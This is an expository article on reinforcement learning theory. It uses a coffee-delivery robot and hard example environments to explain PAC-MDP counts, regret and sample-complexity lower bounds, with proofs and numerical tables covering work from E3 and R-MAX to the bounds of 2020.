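# Lower bounds on learning near-optimal behaviour in large environments, and what they imply for trained agents

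## What it means to learn an optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an "agent" or "learner", takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards choices that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and, more recently, language models.

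Since the late 1990s, theorists have tried to work out how much experience a learner needs before it behaves almost as well as possible. Some of their results are guarantees that a particular algorithm will reach this level within a certain number of attempts. The others are lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can reach it with less than a certain amount of experience in the hardest environments of a given size. For large environments the lower bounds are astronomically large, yet people train agents in large environments with ordinary amounts of experience. Explaining this requires a few definitions.

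### A small environment

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Theorists write S for the number of states and A for the number of actions.

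A delivery robot is a useful example because its states and actions can be counted by hand. artint.info's *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of the AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes a robot that moves around a ring of four rooms (clockwise, the coffee shop, Sam's office, the laboratory and the mail room). We can simplify the example so that a state records only the robot's location and whether it has coffee, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 states. The robot has four actions: move clockwise, move counterclockwise, pick up coffee and deliver coffee. An action that makes no sense in a given state, such as picking up coffee in the mail room, changes nothing. There are therefore 8 × 4 = 32 state-action pairs.

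The robot's task is to bring coffee to someone in the laboratory. It begins there empty-handed and has six steps, after which it starts over. It earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee there and 0 for everything else. Each run is an *episode*, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, H. The robot needs two moves to reach the coffee shop opposite the laboratory, one step to pick up the coffee, two moves to return, and one step to deliver it, so six steps are exactly enough.

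A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. In a task with a fixed horizon it may also depend on how many steps remain. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, and the *value* of a policy π from a state s is the return one should expect on average:

V^π(s) = E_π[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | s₁ = s ]

Suppose the robot chooses among its four actions uniformly at random. Over six steps there are 4⁶ = 4,096 equally likely sequences of actions, and only four of them deliver coffee (either way round the ring to the coffee shop, and either way back). The value of the random policy is 4/4,096, or about one delivery in a thousand episodes. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible value from every state; here its value from the start is 1. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the optimum. With ε = 0.1, the robot must deliver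 the coffee with probability at least 0.9.

None of this involves learning yet. Anyone with the full description of the environment can compute the optimal policy at a desk, by working backwards from the last step. With one step left, only the state "in the laboratory with coffee" is worth anything. With two steps left, holding coffee in the office or the mail room is worth 1 as well, because a move and a delivery still fit. Carrying on like this back to the first step gives an optimal action everywhere. The general formula is the Bellman equation,

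V*_h(s) = max_a [ r_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a) · V*_{h+1}(s′) ],

where p_h(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. In words: take the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of wherever it leads. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, draw the line between the two subjects here. Classical MDP theory assumes a fully known model, whereas in reinforcement learning the dynamics are unknown at first and the agent has to learn about them by interacting. Experience is the price of that missing description.

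Many papers drop the fixed horizon, let the task run forever, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. The two settings are not quite equivalent, but Langford explains in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that similar results hold for slightly altered algorithms, with 1/(1−γ) in place of the horizon. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

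### Scoring a learner

A learner changes its policy as it goes, so there is no single value to judge it by. Suppose the coffee robot goes through a hundred episodes like this:

| Episodes | What the robot does | Value of its policy | Shortfall per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | never brings coffee back | 0 | 1 |
| 41–60 | brings coffee back, then delivers it or wanders off with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
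| 61–90 | delivers with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 91–100 | tries something else, which never works | 0 | 1 |

The *PAC-MDP* score counts the episodes in which the policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. With ε = 0.1 the count is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70. The thirty episodes at 0.95 are within ε of the optimum, so they don't add to the count, while each episode of the late relapse counts as much as an early failure. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, its count over an endless run stays below some polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A polynomial bound may grow fourfold or eightfold when S doubles, but it cannot keep doubling with each added state.

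*Best-policy identification* ignores how the robot fares along the way. The learner explores, stops, and names one policy, which must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ. The score is the number of episodes before it stops. Had the robot stopped after episode 60 and named the 0.95 policy, its score would be 60. The difficulty is that the robot has no access to the value column of the table, only to its own record of moves and deliveries, so it needs a rule for stopping. Kaufmann (2025), in *Regret versus Sample Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives one: maintain an upper and a lower estimate of the best achievable value, and stop once they lie within ε of each other. (Papers use the term *sample complexity* both for this number and for the PAC-MDP count, which is a regular source of confusion.)

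*Regret* adds up all the shortfalls, large and small. Over K episodes it is

R_K = Σ_k ( V* − V^{π_k} ),

where π_k is the policy in episode k. For the robot that comes to 40 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.05 + 10 × 1 = 61.5 cups of coffee that an optimal robot would, on average, have delivered.

The right measure of learning depends on whether results during learning matter. Kaufmann's example is a clinical study. Regret is the right measure if the aim is to cure as many patients as possible during the study, and identification is the right measure if the aim is to find the best treatment quickly, without trying to cure the participants. Algorithms for the two purposes distribute their trials differently. In one of her plots, a regret-minimising algorithm gives 436 trials to a single option, while an identification algorithm gives 771 to one option and 459 to another, because it needs good data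 on the options that are nearly as good to determine which is best.

### From one score to another

A learner with low regret can also produce a good policy by picking one of its K episodes uniformly at random and outputting the policy it followed in that episode. The expected shortfall of that policy is the average shortfall, R_K/K. For the coffee robot this is 0.615, which is far too high, but a good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than K, typically like C√K, where C depends on the size of the environment. The average shortfall then shrinks like C/√K. By Markov's inequality, the chosen policy's shortfall exceeds ε with probability at most δ once the average is at most εδ, which takes K = C²/(ε²δ²) episodes.

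That formula gives a larger sample size than necessary because it scales with 1/δ². Kaufmann compares it with the lower bound for identification, in which δ appears only as log(1/δ). For a 1% chance of failure, 1/δ² is 10,000 and log(1/δ) is about 4.6. Algorithms that decide from the data when to stop can achieve the log(1/δ) dependence.

A PAC-MDP guarantee does not in general imply a limit on regret. Suppose the robot settles at 0.95 after its hundred episodes. With ε = 0.1, its PAC-MDP count stays at 70, but its regret grows by 0.05 an episode, adding 5,000 cups over the next 100,000 episodes. So a learner can meet the PAC-MDP condition without ever becoming optimal. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proposed a stricter condition, Uniform-PAC, which requires the count to stay within its bound for every ε at once. A learner that meets this condition cannot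 settle at any fixed shortfall, and the condition implies a limit on regret. The paper's algorithm comes within a factor of the horizon of the best possible on both the count and regret.

### What a lower bound rules out

The basic lower bound, as Langford states it, is that for every algorithm there exists an MDP that requires on the order of S × A explorations before the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least one half. The order of the quantifiers matters because it allows the hard MDP to be different for each algorithm.

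A "learner" programmed to go counterclockwise twice, pick up coffee, go back and deliver it, whatever happens, has zero regret in the coffee environment from the first episode. No positive lower bound on regret can therefore hold for every algorithm in that one environment. But if the coffee shop and the mail room swap places, the same program never delivers a cup. A lower bound that covers every algorithm must therefore consider a whole class of environments and judge each algorithm by the one where it does worst. This is called the *minimax* criterion. When some algorithm's guarantee matches the lower bound up to constant factors, the worst-case regret for that class is known up to those factors.

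The same example, with eight states and four actions, shows the reason for S × A. Suppose the reward is now on just one of the 32 state-action pairs, chosen at random, and the learner has to find out which. A learner that has tried fewer than 16 pairs has less than an even chance of having found it.

Harder instances add noise. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, hide one action that raises the chance of reaching the reward only slightly, so that a learner must try each candidate many times to tell it from the others. Their theorem covers algorithms that deliver an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ in every finite episodic MDP. For any such algorithm there is an MDP, with transition probabilities that may change from one step of the episode to the next, in which it needs on average at least

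(1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ)

episodes. The robot's numbers (S = 8, A = 4, H = 6), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, give about 600.

The figure of 600 episodes applies to some other environment with eight states, four actions and six steps, not to the coffee round. Nothing in the coffee round is random, and a learner that knew this in advance would need at most 32 episodes, one to test each state-action pair. The theorem also does not cover algorithms that give up the guarantee in some environments to do well in the rest, which matters a good deal for the agents people train.

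Convergence theorems describe what a learner achieves in the limit, without bounding how much experience it needs to get there. For example, Q-learning is a common algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. These estimates converge on the true values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The theorem is consistent with a robot mastering its coffee round after fifty episodes or after 10³⁰. Theorems of this type also appear in arguments about whether trained AI systems come to pursue reward.

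### How the number of states grows

Thirty-two state-action pairs are easy to handle, but the textbook's robot must also track whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot is carrying mail. Each of these yes/no facts doubles the number of states, taking it from 8 to 64. With the textbook's six actions, that makes 384 pairs. Adding a battery gauge would multiply the number of states again.

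artint.info's *Representation Scheme*, from an earlier edition of the same book, continues the arithmetic. Thirty yes/no features give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. A black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels, tiny by any standard, has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 271 digits. In between, a hundred yes/no features give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A learner that visited a billion states every second would need some 40 trillion years to see each of them once, and a cost in proportion to S × A is then beyond any physical learner. Langford finds the S × A bound "relatively unsurprising", since a policy in the form of a lookup table has S × A entries to begin with.

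However, such a robot would normally be described by its features rather than by a list of its states. Poole and Mackworth, on artint.info, point out that most actions do not affect whether Sam wants coffee, a regularity that a state-by-state table cannot express directly. The bounds above are *tabular*, meaning that they treat every state separately, and the environments they cover include those in which learning about one state gives no information about another. An environment described by features may be far more regular than that, but it need not be. Since 1998, theorists have been trying to establish how much experience an agent needs to learn an optimal policy, and what follows for agents that cannot get that much.

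## 1998 to 2009: the first efficient exploration algorithms and the first lower bounds

Before 1998, theorists could prove that a learner in a general MDP would eventually behave optimally, but they could not bound how long it would take. The convergence theorem for Q-learning, for example, assumes endless exploration but gives no method for achieving it. Kearns and Singh reviewed the literature in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) and found finite bounds only for special cases. The closest to a general bound was a 1994 result by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter, which assumed that the agent could return to a starting state at any moment. Kearns and Singh gave the first finite bound for an agent that explores an unknown environment in one continuous run, without resets. They presented it in 1998 and published the full journal version in 2002.

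### The combination lock

A deliberately difficult environment, which Langford calls a "keylock" MDP, shows why exploration needs a method. It has 20 states in a row and two buttons, 0 and 1. In each state, one button moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the beginning. Pressing the correct button in the last state gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. If an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent earns the reward only by pressing the correct button at every step.

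An agent that presses buttons at random opens the 20-state lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. It needs about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of opening it at least once. With 30 states, the probability per episode falls to about one in a billion.

Q-learning agents commonly use a slightly cleverer strategy, β-greedy, which takes a random action with probability β and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. This hardly helps in the lock, because the agent sees no reward until it has opened the lock once, so its estimates give no information about which button to press. Langford shows more generally that in some MDPs β-greedy needs, with probability at least one half, on the order of A^S explorations to find a near-optimal policy. The convergence theorem still applies, so the agent will learn the combination after about a million episodes.

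A person who wrote down what every button did and never repeated a known mistake would open the lock much sooner. Nothing in the lock is random, so each of the 40 state-button pairs needs only one test. Each failed episode would eliminate at least one of the 20 wrong buttons, so there could be at most 20 failures. Few environments are this hard to explore at random, and random exploration often does well in practice, but a guarantee for every MDP has to cover the lock too.

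### E3: an explicit choice between exploring and exploiting

Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), counts what each action has led to in each state and divides the states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its recorded frequencies to be close to the true probabilities.

In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. If a state becomes known after m visits, then S(m−1)+1 steps of this "balanced wandering" must make at least one state known, and S × m steps must make all of them known.

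When the agent reaches a known state, it works out two plans on a partial model of the environment. The model contains the known states, with their estimated transitions, and one extra state that stands for everything else. The exploitation plan is the policy with the highest return over the next H steps, if the extra state pays nothing. The exploration plan is the policy most likely to reach the extra state within H steps. If the exploitation plan comes close enough to the best achievable return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan. (The comparison requires the best achievable return as an input, an assumption that Kearns and Singh remove later in the paper.)

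The guarantee depends on the "Explore or Exploit" lemma. If the optimal policy, which the agent does not have, collects nearly all of its return inside the known states, the exploitation plan will do about as well, because the model is accurate there. If confining the optimal policy to the known states would lower its return by more than some amount α, that policy must leave them with probability at least α/G, where G is the largest return possible in H steps. The exploration plan will leave them with at least that probability. Each departure adds a visit to an unknown state, and at most S × m such visits are possible before every state is known.

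The total number of actions taken and the total computing time are therefore polynomial in S, H, 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the rewards and the number of actions available in each state. The dependence on H is unavoidable, which Kearns and Singh illustrate with an example that has two states and one action. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward, and at each step it has a tiny probability Δ of moving to a state that gives a high reward forever. The agent has nothing to learn, but it still takes about 1/Δ steps to reach the reward. Kearns and Singh therefore compare their agent only with policies whose average reward comes close to its long-run value within H steps.

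E3's guarantee is weaker when future rewards are discounted. An agent scored on average reward over a very long run can make up for early mistakes, but discounting gives the early steps most of the weight, so later success cannot compensate. In the discounted case, E3 stops in some state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from there on.

### R-MAX: optimism does the work

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) found that an agent does not have to choose between exploring and exploiting. Their algorithm, R-MAX, follows a single plan.

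1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown pair leads to a fictitious state that pays the maximum possible reward, R_max, at every step from then on.
2. Compute the best H-step plan in this model and follow it.
3. Record where each unknown pair leads and what it pays. After the m-th visit, mark the pair as known and replace its fictitious entry with the recorded frequencies.
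4. Compute a new plan in the corrected model and carry on.

In the lock, m = 1 is enough. The agent at first treats every button as a jackpot, so it presses one, say 0 in the first state, lands back at the beginning, and records in its model that the button leads there. It still treats button 1 in the first state as a jackpot, so it presses that, reaches the second state, and finds two more untested buttons. Where its first guess in a state was right, the agent will still come back to test the wrong button, which a person would not bother to do. But there are only 20 wrong buttons and it presses each at most once, so it fails in at most 20 episodes, however long it runs.

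The proof that this works in general is short. Let p be the probability that the agent, following its plan, runs into an unknown pair within the next H steps, and measure value as average reward per step. Two facts are needed. The plan's value in the model is at least the true optimal value, because the model never underrates an unknown pair. And the model and the real environment (near enough) agree on every run that avoids unknown pairs, so the two values can differ by at most p × R_max. Therefore

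actual value ≥ model value − p·R_max ≥ optimal value − p·R_max.

If p is below α/R_max, the agent is already within α of optimal. If p is larger, it has a decent chance of learning something. The agent cannot tell which case it is in, and doesn't need to. Learning has to end because each of the S × A pairs needs only m visits.

Brafman and Tennenholtz note that a standard survey had already listed optimism of this sort under "Ad-Hoc Techniques", and that the standard textbook called it a "simple trick". Their contribution was to prove that it works, even in two-player games, where an opponent may try to stop the agent from exploring. An opponent who does so keeps the agent among pairs whose values it has right, so the agent earns what it expected.

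The original proof sets m at roughly (4·S·H·R_max/ε)³. For eight states, a six-step plan, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1 per step, that comes to about seven billion visits to each pair. This figure is not a practical recommendation for running the algorithm, but it shows how large a polynomial bound can be.

### Counting the bad steps

E3 and R-MAX came with slightly different notions of success, and both leaned on assumptions about how fast policies settle down. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis at University College London, replaced them with a single count. Run the algorithm once, without resets, and let s_t be the state at step t. The *sample complexity of exploration* is the number of steps t at which

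V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where V^{A_t} is the expected return of the algorithm itself from that moment on. This is the PAC-MDP count from the coffee robot's table, taken over the steps of one endless run instead of over episodes.

The value on the left is that of the learning algorithm, including whatever it will later try and learn, not that of a policy frozen at step t. The definition always compares this value with the best achievable from the agent's current state. The agent therefore need not know how to behave in states it never visits, and if it has reached a bad part of the environment, the standard is lower.

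Kakade proved that the count for a version of R-MAX has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the run. Apart from H, ε and logarithms, the bound grows like S²A. A full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, one for each possible next state from each of the S × A pairs, so this growth seems natural for an algorithm that builds a model. But his lower bound grows only like SA, the same as the lower bound he proved for an agent with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample from any state and action on request. Kakade took this as a hint that a learner can act well without an accurate model. For environments without randomness, his upper and lower bounds match, so the gap comes from having to estimate probabilities.

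### The bounds of 2009

Delayed Q-learning, introduced in a 2006 paper by Strehl, Li, Littman and two colleagues, has a sample-complexity bound that is linear in S. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) applies the same analysis to it and to R-MAX. Delayed Q-learning never builds a model of the environment. Like Q-learning, it stores one estimate per state-action pair. All the estimates start too high, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state.

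The agent delays each update until it has tried a state-action pair m times. It then averages the m observed outcomes, where each outcome is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the average is clearly below the current estimate, the agent replaces the estimate with the average plus a small bonus, to keep it on the high side, and discards the m samples. Otherwise it leaves the estimate unchanged. If no other estimate changed during the full batch either, it stops collecting data on that pair until another estimate changes.

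With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the number of steps on which each algorithm falls short by more than ε is at most, up to constants and logarithms:

| Factor | R-MAX | Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | SA | SA |
| Visits to a pair before an update, m | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) |
| Updates per pair | 1 | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) |
| Bad steps for each useful visit or update | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) | 1/(ε(1−γ)²) |
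| **Product** | **S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)** | **SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)** |

The extra S in R-MAX's m comes from learning a model, which requires estimating a distribution over S possible next states. The total error of that estimate shrinks like √(S/m). Delayed Q-learning only has to estimate the average of a single number, which takes the same number of samples however many next states there are. The ε² arises because halving the error of an average takes four times the data. The (1−γ)⁴ arises because an error in one step's estimate affects the whole horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, and the return it distorts can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Each estimate must therefore be accurate to about ε(1−γ)², and squaring that gives the fourth power.

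Delayed Q-learning has a smaller m than R-MAX, but it uses each batch of samples only once and may need many batches. An estimate starts as high as 1/(1−γ) and falls in steps of about ε(1−γ), so it may need 1/(ε(1−γ)²) updates. R-MAX updates each state-action pair only once.

Both algorithms share the remaining factor, which comes from the explore-or-exploit argument. If the agent is currently acting badly, it has a chance of at least about ε(1−γ) of learning something within the next 1/(1−γ) steps, so it may take 1/(ε(1−γ)) stretches of that length before it does.

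Neither bound is always smaller. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, R-MAX's is about 10⁹·S²A and Delayed Q-learning's is about 10¹²·SA, so Delayed Q-learning's is smaller only with more than a thousand states. Strehl and colleagues also show that both bounds shrink if the agent starts with upper limits on the values of state-action pairs that are tighter than the maximum possible value. With high probability, R-MAX then never tries a pair whose limit is more than ε below the value of the best action in that state, so its bound no longer counts that pair.

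### The 2009 lower bound

The same paper has a new lower bound, of order

(SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ).

Strehl and colleagues prove it with an environment made up of unrelated gambling problems. In each main state, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. Each other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, except that in some states one of them gives 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each gamble, the agent passes through a dummy state and then moves to a random main state.

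To act well, the agent must find out in each state whether one of the gambles beats the safe action. If ε = 0.01, it must tell whether a coin lands heads 50% or 52% of the time. Getting this right 95 times in 100 takes nearly 7,000 flips of each coin. The number of flips grows like 1/ε², and the agent has about A coins to test in each of about S states. The factor S appears because flipping the coins in one state reveals nothing about those in another. The logarithm appears because the agent must be right in every state at once, so to keep the overall chance of failure at δ, it must hold the chance of a mistake in each state to about δ/S.

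The proof covers algorithms that choose their actions deterministically and update their policy only in the state they have just visited. Strehl and colleagues adopted both restrictions for convenience and expected the bound to hold without them. Their bound does not depend on the horizon, though they believed a more careful analysis would add a factor of at least 1/(1−γ)².

Kakade's earlier lower bound grew only linearly with 1/ε and had no logarithm of S. The new lower bound matches Delayed Q-learning's dependence on the number of states, which settled that the number of bad steps in the worst case grows in proportion to S, up to a logarithmic factor. Most of the rest was still open. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the new lower bound is about 100·SA (ignoring the logarithm), ten orders of magnitude below the upper bound for Delayed Q-learning.

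Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, soon closed part of the gap by changing R-MAX to keep collecting fresh batches of data on known state-action pairs. This reduced its dependence on S from quadratic to linear, so building a model does not inherently require the extra factor of S. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

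### Polynomial in the number of states

The convergence theorems had left open how long learning takes. For a finite environment that an agent can observe fully, these results show that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under random exploration, but grows at most polynomially under optimistic exploration.

An algorithm that is polynomial in S is exponential in the number of yes/no features, because each added feature doubles S. Each one therefore doubles the bound for Delayed Q-learning and quadruples the one for R-MAX, so ten more features multiply them by about a thousand and about a million, respectively. Optimism cuts the episodes needed in a 20-state lock from a million to 20, but a world with 20 yes/no features has about a million states, and an optimistic agent tests every action in each one it can reach. With 30 features, six actions and ε = 0.1, the 2009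 lower bound is about 640 billion bad steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

Kearns and Singh acknowledge that the state space may be so large that a learner needs function approximation, and they leave that case to future work. Kakade calls polynomial dependence on S acceptable for small environments, but describes the state space in many realistic settings as "prohibitively large or infinite". He also discusses a method by Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng that needs a number of samples independent of S. However, it requires a generative model, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the horizon, so it is as impractical for long tasks as R-MAX is for large environments.

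The other way to avoid the lower bound is to assume more about the environment. Strehl and colleagues list several kinds of structure that bring an exponential saving, including "factored" MDPs, in which each feature's next value depends on only a few other features. There, what the agent learns in one state carries over to many others. An agent that relied on this carryover in the gambling environment used to prove the lower bound could make more mistakes as a result.

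## 2010 to 2026: the exact cost per state and action

For a small discounted problem (γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1), the 2009 bounds put the worst-case number of bad steps between 100 and 10¹² for each state-action pair. By 2012, for environments in which an action has at most two possible outcomes, the lower and upper bounds matched at about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Every improved bound kept the factor S × A. The gap had come from an extra S in some of the upper bounds and from the powers of the horizon and of 1/ε.

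### Closing the gap

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) studied the total regret over T steps of an agent that runs without resets. This regret depends on the size of the environment and also on how long the agent may need to recover from a mistake. They therefore introduced the *diameter*, D. For any two states, there is a policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest such average over all pairs of states.

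The coffee robot's environment has a diameter of 5 if the robot runs without restarts and can hand over coffee only in the laboratory. One of the slowest trips, from being in the laboratory empty-handed to being there with coffee, takes two moves, a pick-up and two moves back. If the agent can never reach some state from some other state, the diameter is infinite, and learning without resets becomes hard for a different reason.

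Darwiche Domingues and colleagues report the 2010 lower bound on regret as being of order √(DSAT). In an episodic task the agent returns to the start every H steps, so it needs at most 2H steps on average to get from one reachable state to another. Substituting H for D and HK for T gives a bound of order √(H²SAK) over K episodes.

For discounted tasks, the expression that emerged in 2012 was

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²).

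Azar, Munos and Kappen reached it by counting samples for a learner with a generative model. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* reached it for an agent that has to move through the environment, counting the steps on which the agent's policy is not near-optimal. Its lower bound covers learners that use their history in any way, without Strehl and colleagues' restrictions. Its upper bound is narrower, because it assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states and that the learner knows which two. One can rewrite any MDP in this form by replacing each action with a tree of two-way branches, but this adds so many states that the bound grows with S² again.

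Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed length, such as software that tutors one student after another for a yearly exam. An earlier upper bound for this setting grew with the tenth power of S. Their upper bound is of order C·SAH²/ε² episodes, where C is the largest number of states that can follow a single action, and their lower bound is of order SAH²/ε². The two bounds differ by a factor of C, which can be as large as S. They nearly agree when C is small, as it is for a robot that can only move to a neighbouring room.

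However, their lower bound applies only when δ is below about 1/5,000 and ε is below about H/35,000. For a 100-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step, that means an error of less than 0.003 in the return. The bound also covers only learners that output a deterministic policy.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) and Jin and colleagues (2018) then proved upper bounds on episodic regret. As far as Darwiche Domingues and colleagues knew, nobody had written out the translation of the √(DSAT) lower bound into episodes, and only a sketch existed of the lower bound for transitions that change from one step of the episode to the next. In 2020 they proved both, along with the lower bound for identifying a good policy, using a single family of hard environments.

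### The hard environment

The smallest convenient member of the family has eight states, four actions and six steps, the same as the coffee task. Every episode begins in a single waiting state. There is also a good state and a bad state, and the other five states form a tree with a root and four leaves, one for each action.

1. The agent starts in the waiting state. It can leave at step 1, or wait and leave at step 2.
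2. It moves to the root and from there to the leaf of its choice. None of this is random.
3. In the leaf it takes one of the four actions, and a coin toss sends it to the good state or the bad state, where it stays until the episode ends.
4. The good state pays 1 at step 5 and 1 at step 6. Nothing else pays.

Payment starts late enough that an agent that waited has reached its end state too, so waiting costs nothing.

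The coin is fair except for one combination of leaf, action and moment, for which the good state comes up with probability 0.6. An agent that always uses this combination earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per episode on average, and one that never uses it earns 1. If ε is 0.1, this difference is 2ε, so a policy has to use the combination more than half the time to come within ε of the optimum.

There are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, and each episode tries exactly one. This makes the environment equivalent to a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown odds. Here there are 32 arms, and at most one is better than the rest.

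Larger members of the family have a deeper tree. With A actions and d levels, the tree has A^(d−1) leaves, which is always at least a quarter of all the states. The agent can leave the waiting state at any of the first H/3 steps. The number of arms, n, is therefore at least

(H/3) × (S/4) × A = HSA/12.

The tree must fit into the episode, so H has to be at least 3d. That leaves at least H/3 steps on which the good state gives a reward.

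Unlike the combination lock, this environment is easy to navigate. The agent can try any arm in any episode, and the proof holds even if the agent has the complete map and knows the odds of every coin but one. The agent only doesn't know whether there is a good arm and, if so, where it is.

### The proof

M is the number of steps on which the good state gives a reward. The good arm reaches the good state with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ = 2ε/M. In the small example, M is 2 and Δ is 0.1. In the *blank* environment, every coin is fair. Environment i is the same except that arm i has the advantage Δ.

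The proof counts the episodes a learner uses in the blank environment. Every policy is optimal there, so the learner could stop at once, name any policy and be right. But its guarantee must also hold in environment i, and the learner can tell the two environments apart only by trying arm i.

**How much one try reveals.** The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

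kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)),

the average evidence that one toss of the first coin gives against the claim that it is the second. For a fair coin against one with ½ + Δ, it comes to −½·log(1−4Δ²), which is at most 4Δ² as long as Δ is no more than ¼. Tries of other arms add nothing, because the other arms are identical in the two environments. If N_i is the number of times the learner tries arm i, and E₀ stands for an average in the blank environment, then the total evidence it collects there is

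E₀[N_i] · kl(½, ½+Δ) ≤ E₀[N_i] · 16ε²/M².

**How much the guarantee requires.** Let G_i be the event that the learner ends up naming a policy that plays arm i more than half the time. In environment i only such a policy is within ε of the optimum, so G_i must happen there with probability at least 1−δ. In the blank environment it happens with some probability P₀(G_i). The learner's data cannot make an event likely in one environment and unlikely in the other unless they contain enough evidence to separate the two. In exact terms, the total evidence must be at least the divergence between the two probabilities of G_i, and that divergence is at least

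(1 − P₀(G_i))·log(1/δ) − log 2.

Combining the two gives the number of tries that each arm needs:

E₀[N_i] ≥ (M²/16ε²) · [ (1 − P₀(G_i))·log(1/δ) − log 2 ].

Since M is proportional to H, this is on the order of H²/ε² tries.

**Adding up the arms.** Each episode tries one arm, so the N_i add up to K, the number of episodes before the learner stops. A policy can play at most one arm more than half the time, so the probabilities P₀(G_i) add up to at most 1. Summing over all n arms gives

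E₀[K] ≥ (M²/16ε²) · [ (n−1)·log(1/δ) − n·log 2 ].

If δ is at most 1/16, log 2 is at most a quarter of log(1/δ), and because there are at least four arms, the lost 1 is at most a quarter of n. At least half of n·log(1/δ) therefore remains in the bracket:

E₀[K] ≥ n · (M²/32ε²) · log(1/δ).

Putting in n ≥ HSA/12 and M ≥ H/3 gives the constant 12 × 9 × 32 = 3,456 and the theorem:

E[K] ≥ (1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ).

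The theorem requires ε to be at most H/24, which keeps Δ at or below ¼. It covers learners that output either randomised or deterministic policies.

In the small example, with δ = 0.05, the second-to-last formula requires an average of 37 tries on each of 32 arms, or about 1,200 episodes. The theorem gives 600 from the coffee robot's numbers because it counts only a quarter of the states as leaves, while half the states in this tree are leaves.

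The result extends to the PAC-MDP count. Suppose an algorithm plays a deterministic policy in each episode and is guaranteed to have at most N bad episodes in every environment of the family. After 2N + 1 episodes, the policy it has played most often must be optimal, since otherwise more than N episodes would have been bad. This gives a way to identify a good policy in 2N + 1 episodes. The theorem sets a minimum on the number of episodes needed to identify one, so N cannot be much below half of that minimum.

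### What the bound comes to

The table applies the formulas to the small example and to two larger environments, with δ = 0.05 throughout. The "full formula" is the bound with n and M, before the rounding that produces the theorem.

| | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States S | 8 | 1,111,114 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Actions A | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Steps per episode H | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Permitted error ε | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
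| Leaves | 4 | 1 million | 10³⁰ |
| Moments to leave | 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Arms n | 32 | 330 million | 3.3 × 10³² |
| Chance of the good state, best arm | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| Average tries per arm | 37 | 337 | 121 |
| Episodes, full formula | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10³⁴ |
| Episodes, theorem | 600 | 9.6 billion | 10³⁴ |

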